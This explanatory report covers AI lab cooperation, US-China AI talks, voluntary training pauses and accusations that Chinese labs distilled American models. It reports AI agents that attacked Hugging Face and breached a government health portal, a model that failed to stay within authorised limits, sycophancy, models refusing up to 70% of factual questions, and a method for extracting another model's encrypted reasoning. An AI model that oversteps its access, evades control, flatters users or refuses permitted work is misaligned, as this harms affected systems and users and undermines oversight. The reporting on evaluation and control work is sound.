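In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used what they learned to write guidance on questions about biology and hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The update doesn't give the number of warnings exchanged or name an attack that one of them prevented, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the sharing has made anyone.

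A lab also can't share a warning about something it hasn't noticed. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained a July attack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

The Forum took on a more commercial use in April 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through it to catch Chinese competitors distilling their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the arrangement. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) adds that the companies worry the copies could threaten national security, while Chinese state media took the news as a sign of American "anxiety".

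This agreement is easy to keep because each company protects its own product by helping the others. It supports the view that Western labs find it easier to work with each other than with Chinese labs, though this is partly because they are cooperating against the Chinese labs. A Chinese lab is now very unlikely to join the Forum, even if the membership criteria allow it.

### The joint tests of 2025

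In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies used the interface available to outside developers, but each relaxed some external safeguards that would have blocked the other's tests.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found the Claude models good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them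 less useful.

Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI released that same month, and neither company showed the other an unreleased model or its training methods. The exercise didn't require either company to fix anything. Wired reported at about the same time that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking the terms of service, but still allowed access for safety tests.

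### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Outside evaluators can now see more of these companies than OpenAI and Anthropic showed each other in 2025. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six-person team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

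Publication was harder to settle. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risk, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing a risk report's section on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

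OpenAI followed on 16 November by making a safety agreement with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what it could and couldn't examine.

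Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could easily discourage someone who wanted to report a broken promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

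In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the White House accord but not the September pledge, and he worries that the company is backing away from the stronger promise.

Anthropic made a promise, OpenAI matched it within hours, and about two months later OpenAI partly carried it out. This is the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes, in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. It produced results without a contract or an antitrust waiver, and METR now works inside both leading labs. But neither company had an obligation to the other, and a company that only matches a rival's promise can decide how much of it to keep.

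Under the White House accord, each of the six signatories should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the document is only 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It argues that the signatories gave up almost nothing, because every frontier lab already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight.

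That is mostly right, but the accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it as a reason for letting in evaluators, and the signatories have since set a date for hiring auditors. It also includes xAI, which has stayed outside most of the other efforts. But it is very weak as a common safety standard, and the companies made their promises to the president, not to each other.

### Two open letters

The open letter of 2023 was the first prominent attempt to get labs to pause together, and none did. Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, and he founded xAI the same year. Two months later, lab leaders including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but called for no restrictions. The labs broke no agreement, since they had not promised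 to pause, but their response suggests that a public appeal won't make a lab stop without assurance that its rivals will stop too.

"Pacing the Frontier", written by employees in July 2026, asked for much less. It urged Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development worldwide. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, says in Nolan's article that they "don't want a pause" but would like the option.

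The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison, a software developer and blogger, later gave a total of 1,324. An early count that thezvi reproduces found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. That was almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, judging by LinkedIn employee counts. Meta's chief scientist also signed, but xAI was conspicuously absent. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* lists Nvidia among the signatories' employers.

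Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI endorsed it more cautiously, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work.

The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, would rather the labs designed the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. So the letter is good evidence that people across rival labs want the means to slow down, although it committed nobody to using them.

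### What labs held back on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up or delayed some of their own work in 2026 without an agreement.

| When (2026) | Lab | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and work on its next model, Astra |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks |
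| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November onwards | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack, according to Holland & Knight. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both decisions were responses to misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models, and the company would have had reason to act whatever its competitors were doing. California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents.

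Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks, though no incident forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

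Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* sharply criticizes the delay, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, in its share prospectus. The critic accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the company kept selling new models in the meantime, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so part of the delay may have had ordinary commercial reasons.

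No lab appears to have slowed down because a rival did. Anthropic's November releases came after OpenAI's September pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan. Releases are a poor guide to the current pace of training, because a lab finishes most of the training before it sells a model. Amodei attributed Anthropic's delay, which came soon after OpenAI's pause, to his company's standards and did not mention OpenAI.

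Labs also find it hard to respond to restraint they can't see. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards" and says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If the labs are in an assurance game, such a pause does little to reassure rivals unless they can verify it.

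A lab can also drop a promise it made only on its own behalf. Anthropic used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but nobody had the power to enforce the pledge. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported at the time.

A company could make this change because it feared being left behind or simply because it found the promise too burdensome. In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The autumn delay is slight evidence against that cynical reading, because Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals. But the delay was only six weeks, and a serious limit on pace might require a much larger sacrifice.

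### Proposals for a limit

On 30 November several labs asked for limits within hours of each other, but each wanted something different. Amodei asked Congress for a law with a waiting period. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common thresholds that no developer would cross without first proving its safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

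OpenAI also published figures for its models' perplexity over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive. This is a useful first step, because labs can't keep to a common threshold unless they measure their models in the same way. But OpenAI again acted alone, and the two leading labs' models are hard to compare by perplexity.

Axios noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Outsiders might not know if two labs had secretly agreed on a limit, but the antitrust risk makes such an agreement unlikely. The labs' employees may press them to go further. According to the same Axios article, many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

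## What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for telling each other about serious AI accidents or attacks. American labs already have a similar practice of warning one another of threats. The agreement is the most practical result of three years of contact between the two countries' officials, companies and scientists, who have otherwise agreed mostly on principles.

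### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The signatories recognised that AI could harm privacy, fairness and human rights, and that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The following year, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly, but it did not join the statement governments issued at the next summit, in Seoul.

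In May 2024 the two governments met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI. A White House security official and a State Department technology envoy led the American side, while China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. That November Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It did not limit commercial labs, and it was presumably easy to reach because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

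The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president. The Asia Society thinks this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it without the support of an agency that understood frontier models and had authority over them. A simpler explanation is that the new president had other priorities, though he might have found a channel with permanent technical staff harder to drop.

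### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the first summit they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Beijing announced this as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to hold them even if one doesn't expect an agreement.

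The talks began a few days before the Washington summit as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirmed in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Bessent told CNBC he wanted protocols for the main risks, including runaway agents and hackers who don't work for any state, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

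One advantage of the arrangement is that both men are senior and already meet regularly, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

In their accounts of the September summit, the White House and China's foreign ministry both reported an incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. The ministry called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.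 China's account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later still referred to AI.

This disagreement is probably harmless for now. It could cause trouble if officials started writing rules, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the agents behind this year's incidents were much weaker.

As Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said others wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading, and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. China was warmer about the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Neither government had proposed a joint limit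 on training.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against illusions about the differences between the countries, and he did not list slowing down as a subject for the talks.

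The Chinese agenda was more specific. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said that the September negotiators had run short of time and had left the details for November. Citing people involved in the Chinese negotiations, it listed three aims, which Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted:

1. The two countries would work out common grades of AI risk, including what counts as a major risk and which behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control.
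2. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.
3. They would discuss AI within a broader framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

Bessent's and Yuyuan Tantian's lists both include incidents, and China's first aim would help with Bessent's exchange on testing. China's third aim matches its usual objection to rules written without its involvement.

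When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, they announced little of this. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official account also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an "action plan" for stable relations, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

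The most notable result came from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Its scope is also unclear, since The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and "major" operations at another. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would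 work or how anyone would monitor it.

Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yet the same week, at the APEC summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should set its own rules, but then the two leaders hadn't agreed on any particular rule.

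The officials' dialogue was supposed to follow the leaders' meeting. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the dialogue as due that month. Abiri thought the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. It isn't clear whether the officials met as planned, so Bessent's list is better read as an agenda than as results.

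### What an incident channel needs

The case for an incident channel is that governments could mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. An OpenAI agent has already breached an Australian government health data portal, so a cross-border incident is plausible.

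A government has to know about an incident before it can warn another government. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, American officials would have had nothing to report until OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing, however good their communication with Beijing was. A duty to report would have shortened the delay after OpenAI made that connection, but it would not have helped OpenAI make it sooner. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would create such a duty in the United States.

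Next, the governments need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, based on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer calls, but the Hugging Face attack might not have met it, since it did little damage. With a threshold based on access, the governments would learn of more incidents early, when a warning is most useful, but companies might have to reveal many embarrassing but minor failures.

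Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would be very unlikely to announce it, and its denial would sound the same as an honest one. The channel could still help with attacks by criminals, which both governments would like to stop.

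A hotline also needs people who can answer it and understand the message. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would have to judge quickly whether an agent was still running and how to stop it. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would also need a way to contact them.

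Protecting secrets may be the hardest requirement. A useful warning might describe how an agent broke into a system, and the other side could learn the method from it. It might also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The former officials who welcomed the dialogue as a way to see China's weaknesses unintentionally gave Beijing a reason to share as little as possible. The governments could limit each message to what the other side needs to defend itself, such as which systems are affected and whether the agent is still active, and leave out how the model works.

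The two militaries' experience suggests this will take time. Their working groups on crisis communication and on unsafe encounters at sea both met in November 2026. But the militaries had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had disclosed in September, because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The AI channel has no such established working groups to build on.

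### Nobody has both the expertise and the authority

The Asia Society argues that mistrust only partly explains why talks on AI achieve so little. In each country, the people who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the people with the power to act on the results. Neither country has an institution that combines the five functions needed to carry out an agreement: evaluating models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, negotiating abroad and getting decisions from top leaders.

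The best American evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it test their advanced models, but the testing is voluntary and the center can't stop a release. Its political position is weak too. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations while they put a new executive order into effect.

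That order set up a classified process for assessing how well models can hack, and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The arrangement gives officials a better view of the most capable models, but it is voluntary and mainly covers cyberattacks. The benchmark is secret because publishing it might reveal something about American hacking operations. American officials would therefore find it awkward to agree with China on when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous.

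In China, the internet regulator controls the registration of AI services, several ministries share industrial policy and research, and the security services watch for cyber threats. None of them both specialises in assessing the risks of frontier models and has authority in the other fields. The nearest counterpart to the American center is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes founded in 2025. Several of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't.

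The officials in charge of the dialogue have the same problem. Even if Bessent and He Lifeng agreed on a rule, each would have to persuade other parts of his own government to apply it. Bessent is close to Trump, but the Treasury has rarely handled AI and he has a small staff for it. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade, while another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology. China's foreign ministry can state principles but cannot direct the ministries that run AI policy.

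This argument is a good explanation of why the two countries might not follow through on a promise after a summit, but a weaker one of why they haven't agreed to limit the pace of development. Trump doesn't want to slow down, and a more capable agency would not change that. Some agreements also don't need an institution with all five functions. A basic warning line needs far less than a treaty on training runs, though a warning is of little use if nobody at the other end can interpret it.

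The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several modest arrangements rather than one treaty. It suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants those capabilities to spread. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such risks since April 2024. Hacking is more sensitive because of China's reported operations against American infrastructure and the American charges of distillation, but most of the incidents behind the new channel have involved hacking.

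### Companies and scientists

Chinese and American AI companies have made similar safety commitments more readily than they have cooperated. Zhipu, one of the main Chinese labs, signed the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. China's government did not join the official statement there, so Zhipu committed to more than its government did. In December 2024, Chinese companies made their own safety commitments. Such commitments can make the two industries' practices more alike without any contact between them. But each company makes commitments only about its own conduct, and an American lab would have no remedy if a Chinese lab broke one.

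American restrictions would hinder closer cooperation even if the companies wanted it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutes able to test frontier models, has been on the American trade blacklist since 2025. The Asia Society says this would make its participation in the dialogue awkward. Chinese researchers also argue that they can't assess a system's safety without examining it, but officials in Washington can easily take their requests for access as an attempt to obtain American technology.

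Scientists have gone further than companies or governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together researchers from China and the West, and have produced several joint statements since 2023. In the first, signed at Ditchley Park in England, the researchers called for coordinated global action on AI risks. In Beijing in 2024, they named "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao signed statements on red lines alongside Western scientists.

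These red lines are more precise than anything Trump and Xi have announced, and they apply to the models themselves. But they are not binding, and Liu Chong's doubts about fixed red lines suggest that Chinese experts don't all favour this approach.

The dialogues are more useful as a source of people whom both sides know. Yao also backed the new Chinese safety association, so some of the scientists who signed the statements are close to the institutions that would advise Beijing. The Asia Society considers this group the most likely source of expertise and trust for an official channel, but says American officials have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

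### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues compared what each country tells its own people, to find topics on which official talks might succeed. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, including laws, standards, company white papers and the papers that labs publish with new models. They left out international declarations, because governments write those for foreign audiences. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read every document line by line in its original language and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or the type of governance it concerned. Two of them then independently rated the overlap between the countries' positions as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

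They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on transparency towards users, for example. An American government framework treats openness about a system and its outputs as the basis of accountability, while a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain information about their models. The two countries' documents also overlapped a good deal on the reliability of AI systems, the use of AI to improve safety, and the involvement of many groups in governance.

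The method has some weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The study used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, although the number of quotations was fairly balanced. The team relied on discussion and spot checks to keep its labelling consistent and did not measure statistically how often different people agreed. Most importantly, a large share of the American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded before the study appeared in 2025. The study therefore describes an overlap with a policy that the United States has partly abandoned.

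Even so, the results are useful for common safety standards. If both countries already expect developers to disclose how their models work and make them reliable, their experts could compare tests without first settling their larger differences. Disclosure and reliability are easy to discuss partly because they don't affect who leads in AI. A shared wish for reliable products is very weak evidence of whether either country would delay a more powerful model.

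### How far the agreements go

Of the five kinds of agreement, the two governments have clearly reached only the least demanding, an agreement in principle to share warnings. They haven't announced what they would report, and nobody has publicly shown that the channel works. This limited progress is understandable, since even the members of the Frontier Model Forum were slow to agree on sharing warnings, and they had no military rivalry or state secrets to worry about.

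The governments have not agreed to test each other's models. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods would involve less cooperation than the joint tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025. Beijing and Washington share the principle that humans should stay in control, but they have no published text setting out what developers should do. Zhipu's commitments in Seoul are closer to a common standard, though they are voluntary and cover only one of the main Chinese labs.

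The two countries have made no agreement on pacing or a pause. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks that Trump can approve talks because he is confident that America is ahead. But Trump gives the same lead as his reason for refusing to slow down, which limits what the talks can achieve. Bessent treats pace as a matter for the companies, and said after the September talks that the labs were free to slow down whenever they liked.

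## Trust between labs, and state control over them

A government can overrule a lab's choice of pace, though Bessent's remark assumes that each lab decides its own. Even a lab that is free to slow down will hesitate unless it believes its rivals will do the same. American and Chinese labs already had little confidence that the other side would slow down, and they had less in 2026, when American companies and officials accused most of the leading Chinese developers of copying American models on a huge scale.

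### The distillation accusations

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without controversy. The American complaint is that Chinese labs use fake accounts to distil other companies' models without permission. The suspicion dates from at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface, according to Just Security.

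In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs (Liu, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, 2026). Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the lab American politicians worry about most, accounted for about 150,000, or roughly 1%.

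Anthropic also explained how it identified the labs. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced some of the accounts to specific researchers. Metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic caught it, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

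The American government then took up the case. In April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused China of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told diplomats in a cable to raise the matter with foreign governments, TechRadar reported. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

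Anthropic published new figures the same month, far larger than February's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* lists the new figures for five labs. Anthropic measured each lab over a different period, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Lab | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
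| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The figure for Alibaba needs some caution because it is five times as large as an earlier total for an overlapping period. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba's traffic rose sharply in July or Anthropic later linked more accounts to the company.

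OpenAI made its most specific accusation on 30 September, when it blamed Moonshot for wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a July campaign to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer. Companies encrypt this reasoning partly because a rival could train on it. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users. But it wasn't sure the users were all one group, and it said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

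### What the accused replied

Most of the accused companies said little, but Moonshot denied the accusation against it. In July Kratsios had claimed to "have information" that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

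Xian's joke is a good reply to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, but it is less effective against the narrower claim in the September advisory. According to Caixin Global (2026), the advisory alleged that Moonshot used Fable's outputs for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These steps come after pretraining and can take much less time, though two weeks would still have been tight.

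China's commerce ministry answered on the companies' behalf, both denying the accusations of distillation and defending the practice as common. In July, it said the American claims had no evidence or legal backing and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, it called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

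The second defence has some merit. The start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and Thinking Machines used another to generate early training data for its own model, according to Fortune (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people also accuse American labs of training on data they had no permission to use. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to build on, so Cursor and Thinking Machines didn't need fake accounts, whereas Anthropic forbids distillation of Claude and doesn't sell it in China.

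Not all large American companies share the labs' alarm. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. Nvidia sells chips to anyone the law allows, and Meta publishes some of its models, so both have less to lose from copying than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

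### What outsiders could confirm

Very little of the evidence is public. The logs belong to the companies making the accusations, and the American agencies haven't shown how they reached their conclusions about particular models. Shen reports that several researchers called the charges against Moonshot "political" or "reckless" for this reason. Even Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

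Independent researchers confirmed that one of the alleged methods works. They took encrypted reasoning from a strong model and gave it to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, until the companies fixed the flaw. The experiment shows that someone could have stolen reasoning this way, but it can't identify who did.

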